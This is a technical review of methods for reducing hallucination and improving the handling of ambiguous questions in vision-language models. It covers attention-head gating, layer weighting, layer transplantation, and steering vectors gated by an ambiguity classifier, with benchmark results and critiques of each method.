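A head's output is the sum of what it copies from the image and what it copies from the text. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, separate these two parts and scale them independently:

O = g_image·O_image + g_text·O_text

Both gates normally equal 1. Reducing g_text has the same effect as reducing the head's attention weights on text after the softmax, without increasing those on the image.

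To choose the heads, they estimate how much each part contributes to the current word. The effect Δ of one part is the change in the word's log-probability when that part is present instead of absent. For a yes/no question, they use the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Measuring this exactly would require separate runs for every head, so they estimate all the effects from a single gradient calculation. They then compute how much each head relies on the image:

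VRI = |Δ_image| / (|Δ_image| + |Δ_text|)

Suppose the model is about to write "fork". In one head, the image part lowers the word's log-probability by 0.4 and the text part raises it by 1.2. The two parts conflict, and the head's VRI is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, so text dominates.

The method edits only heads whose two parts conflict, starting with those that rely least on the image. It lowers the text gate to between 0 and 0.5 if the text supports the word but the image counts against it, as with the fork, and to between 0.5 and 1 if the reverse is true. Editing about 11 heads of each kind worked best on captions. On POPE, the best layers to edit were 8 to 19 in LLaVA-1.5 and 10 to 24 in Qwen-VL-Chat.

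Accuracy on adversarial POPE questions rose from 79.0% to 84.4% in LLaVA-1.5, from 81.0% to 84.7% in Qwen-VL-Chat and from 82.8% to 87.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIRs fell from 50.2% to 32.4%. Which of the two kinds of conflict is edited seems to matter little. In LLaVA, editing both kinds lowered CHAIRs from 52.8% to 34.2%, compared with 34.7% for editing only heads like the one in the fork example and 35.2% for editing only the opposite kind. Weakening text in heads where it dominates may be enough, whether or not the text supports the word.

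Cheng and colleagues warn that their estimates may be noisy when the evidence is ambiguous. Bistable images pose a more basic problem because the evidence for both the duck and the rabbit is in the image, while the method looks for conflicts between the image and the text. The method could also weaken text that the model needs, such as the word "usually" in the question about the blue strawberry, because a head that carries this word may look like one in which text overrides the image.

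### Editing the vision encoder

*Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) intervenes in the vision encoder, before the image reaches the language model. In the encoders examined, attention is spread widely in the early layers, concentrates on a few patches in the middle layers and then spreads out again. In the middle layers, the method finds the 25% of patches that receive the least attention and replaces their value vectors with the image's average value vector. The attention weights in the edited layer stay the same, but these patches now all contribute the same average vector instead of their own information. The method applies to every image.

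In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered CHAIRs from 45.0% to 30.8%, while the F1 score for the objects named hardly changed. Replacing a random quarter of the patches lowered CHAIRs to 39.6% on average. Replacing the most attended quarter lowered it to 42.4%, but increased the share of hallucinated objects among those mentioned. The choice of patches therefore matters, although replacing a random quarter achieved over a third of the improvement.

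Kim and colleagues also kept the captions fixed and measured how the edit changed the probability of each object word. On average, hallucinated objects became about 14% less probable and real ones about 2% less. In the opposite test, multiplying the contribution of the neglected patches by five raised CHAIRs to 57.6% and made the captions much less accurate.

LLaVA's encoder runs before the model processes the question, so the edit removes the same image details whatever the user asks. This could be a problem for a duck-rabbit drawing, where Agate found features of both animals in the encoder. If the patches that support the rabbit reading are among the least attended, the edit would remove some of the evidence for it.

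### How far the gains can be compared

The table shows the CHAIRs each team measured for LLaVA-1.5. The teams used different maximum caption lengths and different ways of choosing words, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Where it acts | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI (Liu and colleagues) | All heads beyond the shallow layers | 46.6% | 24.8% |
| AIR (Sun and colleagues) | 20 heads, mostly in middle and upper layers | 51.8% | 28.8% |
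| CAI (Lei and colleagues) | Last few layers | 56.6% | 39.6% |
| Conscious Gaze (Bu and colleagues) | Middle layers | 54.2% | 51.5% |
| Causal Route Gating (Cheng and colleagues) | About 22 heads, chosen anew for each word | 52.8% | 34.2% |
| Focus Matters (Kim and colleagues) | Middle layers of the vision encoder | 45.0% | 30.8% |

PAI's effect varied widely with the test setup. It lowered CHAIRs by 22 points in the original test, by 14 points when Cheng and colleagues ran it, and by less than 3 when Lei and colleagues did. When Lei and colleagues ran it without contrastive decoding, CHAIRs fell by less than 2 points and accuracy on POPE dropped slightly. In the original paper, PAI also had a smaller effect when the model sampled its words at random, reducing hallucinations from 58.2% to 43.4%. If a paper reports that its new method beats PAI, that result is therefore weak evidence that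 the method is better.

The teams also favoured different layers for intervention. Bu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues got their best results in the middle layers, while Lei and colleagues chose layer 27 after testing only layers 25 to 30. Late edits can plausibly work in LLaVA-1.5, because Song and colleagues found that erasing its image tokens hurts accuracy again near the final layers. Late edits might not work in models without this pattern.

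Some newer models have fewer layers with attention weights to edit. In Qwen3.5-4B, only every fourth layer uses softmax attention. The other attention layers store past tokens in a running state and never compute a separate weight for each one. Applying CAI only to late softmax layers still lowered CHAIRs from 36.2% to 29.8%, while PAI raised it slightly to 37.2%.

The main benchmarks for the six methods are POPE, CHAIR and general question sets such as MME and MM-Vet. None of them tests whether a model acknowledges ambiguity. The closest evidence on ambiguous inputs comes from other attention edits, including Ma and colleagues' gains on AmbiBench and Gandikota and Bau's test with an unspecified comic panel.

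### When more attention makes counting worse

Counting is a useful test of these edits because the model must use the whole image and any object it invents changes the answer. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, a study from a 2026 CVPR workshop, compared 18 attention edits with the unedited model. The researchers asked three models to count up to 50 objects in artificial images with textured backgrounds. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for some of the edits. Early layers are 0 to 7, middle layers 8 to 23 and late layers 24 to 31.

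| Attention to the image | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33% | 19% | 32% |
| Doubled in all layers | 7% | 19% | 16% |
| Halved in all layers | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| Doubled in middle layers, held at 40% elsewhere | 8% | 19% | 17% |
| Strengthened early, weakened late | 37% | 20% | 20% |
| Weakened early, strengthened late | 37% | 19% | 26% |
| Late layers: doubled on objects, halved on background | 35% | 19% | 30% |
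| Image only, in all layers | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The simplest form of the idea behind PAI is to double attention to the image in every layer. This cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 33% to 7%, halved Kimi-VL's, and made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL's. Removing all attention to text made all three models useless, presumably because they could no longer process the question.

The best edits raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by four points, but two opposite schedules produced the same gain, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to stronger visual attention at any particular depth. No edit improved Kimi-VL's accuracy. Alternating between doubling and halving from layer to layer brought its wrong counts closer to the truth, reducing the average relative error from 0.14 to 0.09, but exact answers fell from 32% to 24%.

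The researchers excluded a background of bubbles from these attention tests because the models counted the bubbles as objects. When asked for the number of distinct objects, the unedited 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had an average relative error of 1.21 on this background, compared with at most 0.41 on the other textures. This was the study's closest case to referential ambiguity, since a bubble can reasonably count as an object. Strengthening attention to objects would not resolve the ambiguity, because someone must first decide whether the mask that marks the objects should include the bubbles.

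## Changing how much each layer contributes

The attention edits described so far change where a head gets its information. Other methods change how much a layer or head contributes to the result. "Layer weighting" can refer to any of three very different operations.

| Operation | Formula | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | F = Σ wₖFₖ | Image features, before they reach the language model |
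| Scaling | Y = Σ gₕOₕ | Head outputs inside the language model |
| Contrast | D = A_late − A_early | Attention maps or word scores from two layers |

In the mixing methods, Fₖ holds the image features from one group of vision-encoder layers, and wₖ is that group's weight. In the scaling methods, Oₕ is the vector that head h adds to the hidden state, and gₕ is its gain, normally 1. In the contrast methods, each A is one layer's attention to the image patches, and D shows where attention grew between the two layers. The mixing methods below need training, while the scaling and contrast methods work on an already trained model. Nearly all the tests used questions with one right answer, so any conclusion about ambiguous inputs is an inference.

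### Mixing layers of the vision encoder

LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from layer 23 of its 24-layer encoder. *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) compared versions of the model trained on different layers across 18 benchmarks. Layer 23 had the best average, but layer 18 did better on POPE (87.7 against 86.9) and layer 12 did better on V*-Bench, a test of fine detail (48.7 against 47.6). Layer 6 did poorly on almost every benchmark by itself, but adding it to layer 23 improved scores on the two fine-detail benchmarks by 6.8% on average, more than adding any other layer. The early layers therefore hold useful detail that layer 23 has partly lost.

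The researchers then split the encoder into four groups of six layers and tried five sets of fixed weights. They scored each set relative to the best result on each benchmark. Equal weights scored 0.984 on average, and weights that rose with depth (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) scored 0.997. Only one set scored lower than equal weights, and its average includes an MME score of 472, while the others scored about 1,470. The 472 is probably a misprint, and without it equal weights would have the lowest average. The differences are small either way.

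In the final method, a small network sets the four weights for each input, using the question and a summary of each group's features. The model receives the weighted mixture together with the usual layer-23 features. This method scored higher than equal weights on 13 of 17 benchmarks. The score on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, rose from 7.7 to 10.5, and the score on HR-Bench, another test of fine detail, rose from 35.9 to 40.0. The RealWorldQA score fell from 56.0 to 48.0, which is hard to explain because the same method without one small training term scored 56.4.

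The learned weights are fairly similar across tasks. Layers 13 to 18 received the largest average weight in all six task categories, between 0.31 and 0.39. The weight of layers 1 to 6 ranged from 0.14 for charts and text to 0.20 for fine detail. Part of this evenness comes from the training, which included a penalty for relying too much on one group of layers.

*CCRA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weights layers and image patches jointly. With 24 layers and 576 patches, this gives 13,824 weights per image. Each weight W measures how well one patch's features at one layer match the words of the question, with more important words counting for more. It adds W·F to the original features F, so that features that match the question better count for more. It then weights each layer as a whole, smoothing these weights so that neighbouring layers get similar ones, and finally weights the patches.

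This adds 3.55 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model, an increase of about 0.05%. The table compares both methods with the original model on five of the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Instruction-guided mixing | CCRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about photographs) | 61.9 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 58.1 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
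| MM-Vet (general ability) | 32.8 | 33.5 | 37.5 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 34.9 | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| POPE | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

CCRA's largest gain is on TextVQA, but its ablation results there are odd. Wang and colleagues removed the joint weights, layer weights, patch weights and smoothing one at a time, and each removal cut the score to between 58.2 and 59.1, close to the original model's 58.1. Removing smoothing alone had a surprisingly large effect. On most other benchmarks, removing a part lowered the score by less than two points. Repeated training runs would help show whether the TextVQA result is reliable.

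Both methods make the image features depend on the question, unlike the original LLaVA. In one example, CCRA gave most weight to layers 5 to 8 for a question about the colour in a corner, but favoured layers 16 to 22 for a question about what a baseball player was doing. This helps when questions need different kinds of detail, but two phrasings of the same question may also produce different weights, which gives the wording a new way to affect the answer. Neither team tested paraphrases or ambiguous images.

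### Scaling heads according to depth

Mixing changes the language model's input, whereas Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, scale attention heads inside the model. They worked with three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They assume that early layers mostly extract information from the image, that later layers mostly work with text, and that either stage can fail. They inspected 200 hallucinations by hand and attributed about 16% to failures in the early stage, 20% to failures in the later stage and 10% to both, which leaves more than half unexplained.

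The method picks two kinds of head by their depth and by the share of their attention that goes to the image:

- A perception head is in an early layer and gives the image at least a set share of its attention.
- A reasoning head is in a later layer and gives the image no more than a much smaller share.

In Ocean-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model, perception heads come from layers up to 7 and give at least 22% of their attention to the image. Reasoning heads come from layer 3 onwards and give the image at most 1%. The method multiplies the output of perception heads by 1.16 and that of reasoning heads by 1.30. The two ranges of layers overlap, and the "later" one covers most of the network. The label "reasoning head" also implies more than the definition supports, since any head from layer 3 onwards qualifies if it gives almost no attention to the image.

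Unlike the attention edits, a gain strengthens everything a head copies, including text. In the earlier duck-rabbit example, the head's attention weights were 8.4% for the duck region, 6.9% for the rabbit region and 22.8% for the question word. Multiplying the head's output by 1.16 has the same effect as raising these weights to 9.7%, 8.0% and 26.4%. The duck region still has 1.22 times the weight of the rabbit region.

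Accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 points across five benchmarks and three models, and running time rose by about 2% in one test. The next table shows the average change in accuracy over the five benchmarks when Lu and colleagues scaled one kind of head or both.

| Model | Perception heads only | Reasoning heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +3.6 | +4.0 | +4.8 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | +0.9 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
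| R1-Onevision-7B | +1.3 | −1.2 | +2.2 |

In Ocean-R1, most of the gain came from scaling the reasoning heads, which hardly attend to the image. On HallusionBench, scaling these heads alone raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.4%, while scaling the perception heads alone lowered it to 48.2%. HallusionBench includes optical illusions and is the closest of the five benchmarks to ambiguous input, although its questions have fixed answers. Correcting errors on images that can mislead therefore doesn't always require more visual information.

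Lu and colleagues tried more than 150 combinations of layer boundaries and found a 27.4% difference between the best and the worst, so the boundaries need to be chosen carefully. They chose the boundaries for Ocean-R1 using results on three of the benchmarks they report, so some of its gain may come from fitting the boundaries to those benchmarks. The ablations also don't compare the method with scaling randomly chosen heads in the same layers, which would show whether the choice of heads matters.

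### Contrasting an early layer with a late one

Song and colleagues use the difference between two layers to find the part of a picture that a question is about. The method builds on experiments in which they erased image tokens and found that most models seemed to need the image only up to about layer 18 to 20. In LLaVA-1.5, erasing the tokens hurt accuracy again at layer 29, which they call a "review" layer because the model seems to draw on the image a second time just before it answers.

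A different test supports the early timing. Song and colleagues read answers from intermediate layers of Qwen2.5-VL and found that accuracy was close to zero before layer 18 and then rose. This would be weak evidence on its own, because earlier layers may hold the answer in a form that the output step can't decode.

They also tracked LLaVA's attention across its layers. For the question "What type of plane is this?", the answer was in a logo on the aircraft. Attention to the logo grew until about layer 20, but an irrelevant part of the tail received high attention in every layer. The same pattern held on average across 1,000 TextVQA images on which they had marked the relevant and irrelevant regions.

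Subtracting an early layer's attention map from a late layer's removes what the two have in common. Suppose the tail gets 30% of the attention in both layers, while the logo's share rises from 5% to 20%. The tail ranks first in the late map, but after subtraction it scores 0 and the logo scores 15 percentage points.

The early layer should be one whose map differs strongly from the late map. Song and colleagues measure this with the Hellinger distance

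H(P, Q) = √(Σ(√pⱼ − √qⱼ)²) / √2

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of attention that patch j receives in the two layers. The distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that don't overlap. They fix the late layer at 28 and choose the early layer with the greatest distance from it. Without restrictions, the rule usually picks layer 2. Allowing only layers after 17 worked poorly, probably because their maps already resemble the final one. Allowing only the layers where erasing the image tokens had hurt most worked best. However, the researchers had identified those layers on six of the seven benchmarks that they then used to test the method.

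The method crops the regions where attention grew most and gives the model both the original image and the crop. This changes the input rather than how much each layer contributes to the answer. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks rose by 2.8 points in LLaVA-1.5, 2.4 in LLaVA-NeXT and 2.5 in Qwen2.5-VL. ViCrop, an older method that also shows the model part of the image again but uses a fixed layer to choose that part, gained 1.3, 1.2 and 2.1 points in the same comparison. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model a relevant part of the image again, with the contrast adding less.

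DoLa, a method developed for text-only models, contrasts the word scores of an early and a late layer, so it changes the next-word probabilities directly. It gained only 0.2 to 0.8 points here.

When a question is ambiguous, the cut-out could make the model choose an interpretation too early. If attention grew most on one of several sofas, the model would see that sofa twice and might be less likely to ask which one the user meant.

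### Replacing the first layers of the encoder

All these methods depend on knowing which layers matter. Researchers can investigate this by copying layers into the original model from a version that has the desired behaviour.

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes that an attacker calculates to make a model fail. They used CLIP, the type of encoder in LLaVA, and FARE, a copy of CLIP further trained to resist such attacks. Starting at the input, they replaced more and more of CLIP with the matching parts of FARE.

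On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, standard CLIP classified none of the attacked images correctly. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns pixels into the first patch vectors, raised accuracy to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little. On a set of flower photographs that FARE had not trained on, replacing more layers gradually lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

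The two replaced parts seem to work by discarding information. FARE's embedding layer favours coarse shapes over fine detail, where much of the attack's noise lies. Its first attention part responds very little to the image. Nie and colleagues compared this part's output for a blank white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

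They then imitated both effects without retraining CLIP. Their method, R-Adapt, filters fine detail out of the image and replaces the first attention output h with

h′ = αA + βh

where A is a fixed set of vectors, such as the output for the white image. In the simplest version, α is 1.2 and β is 0, so the first attention part contributes the same thing whatever the picture shows. Averaged over 16 datasets, this raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 48.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.8% to 66.2%. In LLaVA, a version that learns A from attacked images raised correct answers about attacked photographs from 22.6% to 79.4%. Accuracy on the clean photographs fell from 100% to 98.3%.

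This is strong evidence that slightly changing one early layer can make answers more consistent under one kind of irrelevant change. It doesn't show how the filter affects a drawing in which a few fine lines support the second reading.

### Transplanting layers of the language model

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied a failure in which the model overlooks a visible change. They used altered pictures from VLMBias, such as a three-legged ostrich for which the model answers "2". Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 11.6% of the analysed examples right. A copy fine-tuned on VLMBias pairs of one normal and one altered picture got 65.2% right.

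They then replaced layers of the original language model with layers from the copy, starting at the output end. Accuracy rose from 11.6% towards the copy's 65.2% as they replaced more layers. Replacing the last three to five layers helped somewhat, and the largest increase came when they replaced the last 14 to 20 of the 36 layers. Replacing only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%.

These results suggest that the later half of the language model matters, but they don't show which layers cause the failure. A transplanted layer may fail because it receives hidden states from layers it was not trained with. Layers can also depend on each other. Suppose fine-tuning changed layer 15 to represent a third leg in a new way and layer 30 to turn that representation into "3". Transplanting either layer alone would not help, even though both are needed.

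Besides changing how the copy used the image, the training taught it to answer in five steps, including identifying the object and describing the visual evidence, so the later layers may have transferred some of this habit. Because the training pictures came from VLMBias, the 65.2% result may not carry over to other altered images.

Zhou and colleagues therefore made a finer test on the original model, using 197 pairs of pictures. They ran the model on the normal picture and replaced the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, with the state from the altered picture. They measured how far this raised the score of the altered count relative to the usual one. Replacements in the middle layers had little effect. The average shift rose from 0.067 at the input of layer 27 to 0.227 after that layer's attention part, and its feed-forward part added nothing. This depth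 is within the range where Lietzow and colleagues found that models settle conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge.

The altered picture began to influence the answer position around layers 21 to 23. Its influence rose sharply at layer 27 but remained weak, with an average shift of only 0.301 even at the last layer. The model answered only 6 of the 197 altered pictures correctly. Layer 27 is so far a plausible place to intervene, though increasing its contribution might not correct the answers.

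The altered count often seems to be present already in the intermediate layers. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer to read the count from the hidden state. In about half of the cases where the model gave the usual number, a reliable classifier at some intermediate layer gave the altered count a probability above 50%.

### Why early and late layers can both matter

The two replacement experiments are compatible because they replaced layers in different parts of the model. The early layers that Nie and colleagues replaced are in the vision encoder, which finishes running before the language model starts. Zhou and colleagues replaced layers only in the language model.

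The desired behaviour also differs, because an adversarial perturbation leaves the object unchanged and so shouldn't change the answer, while adding a leg to an ostrich should. An encoder that discards detail helps with the noise but could make the extra leg harder to detect. A language model that gives more weight to small visual differences might detect the leg more easily but be more sensitive to noise.

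Zhou and colleagues also show how a model can give consistent answers for a bad reason. They blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Between 29% and 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, but the answers that never changed were still 93.3% correct. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect an object would get many such answers right, and a test of accuracy under blur would count them as robust.

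## Adding a steering vector to hidden states, compared with prompting

When a question could refer to any of several sofas, a steering vector can target whether the model picks one, asks which one is meant or lists them all. Better visual evidence may not help, because the model can already see every sofa. In the experiments with recoloured objects and hidden faces, adding a vector to the hidden states changed which answer the model gave. The same method can push a model towards asking or listing instead of answering, and researchers have tested it on ambiguous inputs.

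### What models do with an unclear question

*RAcQUEt* contains 500 ambiguous questions about real photographs and 240 about generated images. A typical example is "What color is the bus?" for a picture of three buses. The dataset has no reference answers and sorts replies into three classes:

- An explicit reply asks which bus the user means or describes more than one.
- An implicit reply, such as "The bus in the middle is blue", picks one bus but identifies it, so the user can notice a misunderstanding.
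- A high-risk reply, such as "The bus is red", gives no sign that there are other buses.

Four people answered 25 of the questions, and 91% of their replies acknowledged the ambiguity, about half by asking for clarification and half by listing possible answers. The best of eight models, GPT-4o, acknowledged it 43.3% of the time. The models did so only by listing, never by asking. When three of the models described a single object, they chose the largest or most central one in about 77% of cases, compared with 45–52% for a random choice. Their choice therefore depends partly on how the photographer framed the scene.

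Prompting had mixed effects. Adding "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" produced more explicit replies from GPT-4o and LLaVA-34B but fewer from Molmo 7B-D. When prompted for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mentioned several candidates at some point in 69% of its responses, but at most 16.1% of final answers from any of the three models were explicit. The models often mentioned other candidates in their reasoning but left them out of the final answer.

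The generated images show two people of similar size. When asked "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o and Molmo described both people in all but one of 45 images. The models acknowledged the ambiguity much less often when the question contained an adjective that didn't identify either person, as in "What is the heroic person wearing?" They then usually described only the person who fitted a stereotype, such as the one in a wheelchair.

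### Training a model to ask or to list

These were models from 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. In Jang and Kim's tests, GPT-5 used the appropriate strategy for fewer than 1% of the questions that called for clarification. Two projects have tried to correct this with further training, and their datasets were later used for steering.

Jian and colleagues built ClearVQA by having GPT-4 rewrite clear questions from existing datasets to make them ambiguous. Because they knew what each question originally meant, GPT-4 could also play a user who answers "yes" or "no" when the model asks for clarification. They first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on examples of asking for clarification and answering. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more probable. The better reply was a clarifying question if the original question was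 ambiguous and a direct answer if it was clear.

On an even mix of ambiguous and clear questions, the trained 13-billion-parameter model asked for clarification with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.54, compared with 0.71 and 0.44 for GPT-4o with a prompt. The trained model rarely asked unnecessarily, but it missed almost half of the ambiguous questions. On 400 ambiguous questions that people had written for VQAv2, its recall was lower, at 0.41. Letting it ask first raised its score on a standard accuracy measure from 31.6 to 37.9. Replacing the exchange with a caption of the image gave only 33.3, so most of the gain came from the clarification.

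AQuA, Jang and Kim's dataset, has four levels. Level 0 questions are clear. Level 1 questions contain a vague word with an obvious meaning, like the one about the hot dog's toppings. At Level 2, two or three objects fit the question and the model should list them. At Level 3, so many fit that it should ask for clarification. After ordinary fine-tuning, Jang and Kim used reinforcement learning on only 15 questions per level. The reward was 1 for the right strategy, 0.7 if the strategy was right but the reply misstated the image, and 0 for the wrong strategy. The table shows how often each model chose the expected strategy.

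| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prompt explaining the strategies | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, same prompt | 99.8% | 5.9% | 17.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, same prompt | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 99.6% | 92.2% | 61.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both training stages | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% |

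Across the four levels, both stages together raised the small Qwen model from 32.8% to 86.3% and InternVL3-2B from 26.0% to 79.1%. The Level 1 figures exaggerate the improvement. The right response there is a direct answer, as at Level 0, but the scoring treats the two as different strategies, so a model that simply answers "mustard and ketchup" can lose the point. The gains at Levels 2 and 3 are more convincing, and they persisted on photographs from another collection, where the trained Qwen model chose the expected strategy for 76% of Level 2 and 89% of Level 3 questions.

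Training requires labelled examples and changes the model's weights. Steering also needs examples but doesn't change the weights, so a user can switch it on or off for each reply.

### How to make a steering vector

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, built steering vectors from pairs of replies to the same image and question. One reply handles the ambiguity by asking or listing, and the other commits to a single object. For each pair i, they recorded the model's hidden states at layer ℓ for the first reply (h⁺) and the second (h⁻), and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

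v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

While the model writes its answer, they add the vector to the hidden state at every step:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the steering. A positive α should make the model more likely to ask or list, and a negative α should make it less likely. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with an average of (3, 5) for asking and (2, 3) for answering. Then v is the difference, (1, 2). With α = 0.5, a hidden state of (4, 1) becomes (4.5, 2), and with α = −0.5 it becomes (3.5, 0).

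The vector is the same for every image, so it can make the model more likely to reply with a list, but it carries no information about which sofas are in the room. The model still has to get that information from the image tokens.

Riedler and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the pairs. In the free-form contrast, they appended each reply to the image and question. This resembles normal use, but the replies also differ in length and vocabulary, which affects the vector. In the multiple-choice contrast, the prompt contains both replies as options A and B, and the two versions differ only in the final letter. They balanced the letters so that the effect of the letter itself would cancel out. This contrast is cleaner, but the vector comes from multiple-choice prompts and must work on open-ended answers.

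To check what the multiple-choice vectors captured, the researchers used them as simple classifiers. From layer 12 to 16 onwards, the vectors separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly. In the layers the researchers later steered, the vectors identified the kind of reply with at least 99.2% accuracy and the letter with at most 50.2%, which is about chance. The vectors therefore represent the kind of reply that the letter stands for, but adding them won't necessarily make the model write such a reply.

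### Steering alone, a prompt alone, and both

The experiments used three open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2. They tested asking on ClearVQA and listing on AQuA's Level 2. An annotator first checked 1,928 ClearVQA questions and found that only 51.6% were actually ambiguous given the picture. Another 32.8% were clear, and the test used these as its clear questions.

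The researchers chose which layers to steer by testing every layer on separate development questions. Steering layers 20 to 24 together had the largest effect on how often the model asked a clarifying question or listed possible referents, and each dataset separately led to the same choice. They then tuned α for each model and dataset, where possible using values that made at most 5% of outputs degenerate. For prompting, they added "If the question is ambiguous, ask a clarifying question instead of answering." to the ClearVQA prompt, and for AQuA they asked the model to list each possible referent. A smaller language model judged whether each reply contained a clarifying question or a list of referents, and agreed with human annotators on 89–91% of replies.

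Qwen3-VL generated clarification requests for 3% of ClearVQA's ambiguous questions with steering alone, 44% with the prompt alone and 92% with both. None of the three models reached 20% with steering alone. Steering alone had somewhat larger effects on AQuA, where the unedited models already listed objects more often. Using both gave the highest rate for every model on both datasets, although Molmo2 gained less because the prompt alone already had a strong effect on it.

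The combined effect of prompting and steering in Qwen3-VL is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that the models always wrote the most probable next word, so a change in the probabilities has no visible effect until a different word becomes the most probable. Suppose a direct answer scores 6 points higher than a clarifying question before the softmax, the prompt reduces this lead by 5 points and steering reduces it by 2. Neither is enough alone, but together they put the clarifying question ahead. The numbers are invented, and Riedler and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

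The prompt worked better here than the polite offer of "further information" in *RAcQUEt*, probably because it specified exactly what the model should do. Its task was also easier than the one in Jang and Kim's prompt, where the model had to choose among four strategies.

### A gate that sets the sign

With the prompt and positive steering, the models asked for clarification or listed possibilities on 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also on 66.3% of clear ones, averaged over the three models and two datasets. In a test with equal numbers of each, only about 57% of the questions that drew such a reply were ambiguous.

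AmbiSteer adds a gate to prevent this. A linear classifier reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicts whether the question is ambiguous. If it predicts ambiguity, the method steers with a positive α. Otherwise, it uses a negative α to discourage asking and listing. The method keeps the prompt in both cases. The gate is trained on examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, unlike the entropy trigger used for some attention edits.

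With the gate, the models asked or listed on 73.6% of ambiguous questions and 17.0% of clear ones. Riedler and colleagues combine the two rates into a behavioural accuracy, which counts a reply as correct if the model asks or lists on an ambiguous question or answers a clear one directly. Because the test sets are half ambiguous and half clear, the average rates give roughly

without the gate: (86.4 + 33.7) / 2 ≈ 60.1%

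with the gate: (73.6 + 83.0) / 2 = 78.3%

The reported figures, 59.0% and 77.0%, are slightly lower because the researchers count degenerate replies as errors even when they contain the right behaviour.

The next table gives behavioural accuracy for each model. The random gate sets the sign by coin toss, and the perfect gate sets it using the correct label.

| Dataset and model | Prompt | Prompt and steering | Random gate | Classifier gate | Perfect gate |
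|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearVQA, InternVL3.5 | 55.2% | 60.7% | 55.3% | 73.2% | 87.0% |
| ClearVQA, Molmo2 | 60.7% | 55.5% | 52.4% | 75.2% | 96.2% |
| ClearVQA, Qwen3-VL | 63.0% | 51.3% | 49.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| AQuA, InternVL3.5 | 60.7% | 67.3% | 61.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| AQuA, Molmo2 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 56.1% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| AQuA, Qwen3-VL | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.2% | 78.5% | 81.2% |

The classifier gate did better than the prompt alone in every row, by 8.7 to 25.8 points. The random gate shows that varying the sign helps only when it matches the question.

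All three models used the same gate, which reads Qwen3-VL's hidden states. Steering Molmo2 or InternVL3.5 this way therefore requires running Qwen3-VL on every question as well. This extra run is probably avoidable, since classifiers trained on the other two models' own hidden states were about equally accurate.

The gate correctly classified 77.2% of ClearVQA questions and 93.8% of AQuA questions. The ClearVQA result is more impressive because that dataset's clear questions had been written to be ambiguous, so wording does little to distinguish the two kinds. A text-only classifier was correct on 59.2% of ClearVQA questions, compared with 83.7% on AQuA. GPT-5 wrote AQuA's questions with separate instructions for each level, and the Level 0 questions avoided vague words such as "this", so the gate may partly recognise how GPT-5 phrased each kind of question. Each dataset also had its own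 classifier, so the results don't show how one gate would handle unfamiliar kinds of ambiguity.

### Where the remaining errors come from

On ClearVQA, most of the remaining errors came from detection. Excluding degenerate replies, the classifier had misjudged the question in 72.0% to 95.5% of the errors, depending on the model (127 of 134 for Qwen3-VL). With a perfect gate, Molmo2's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 96.2%.

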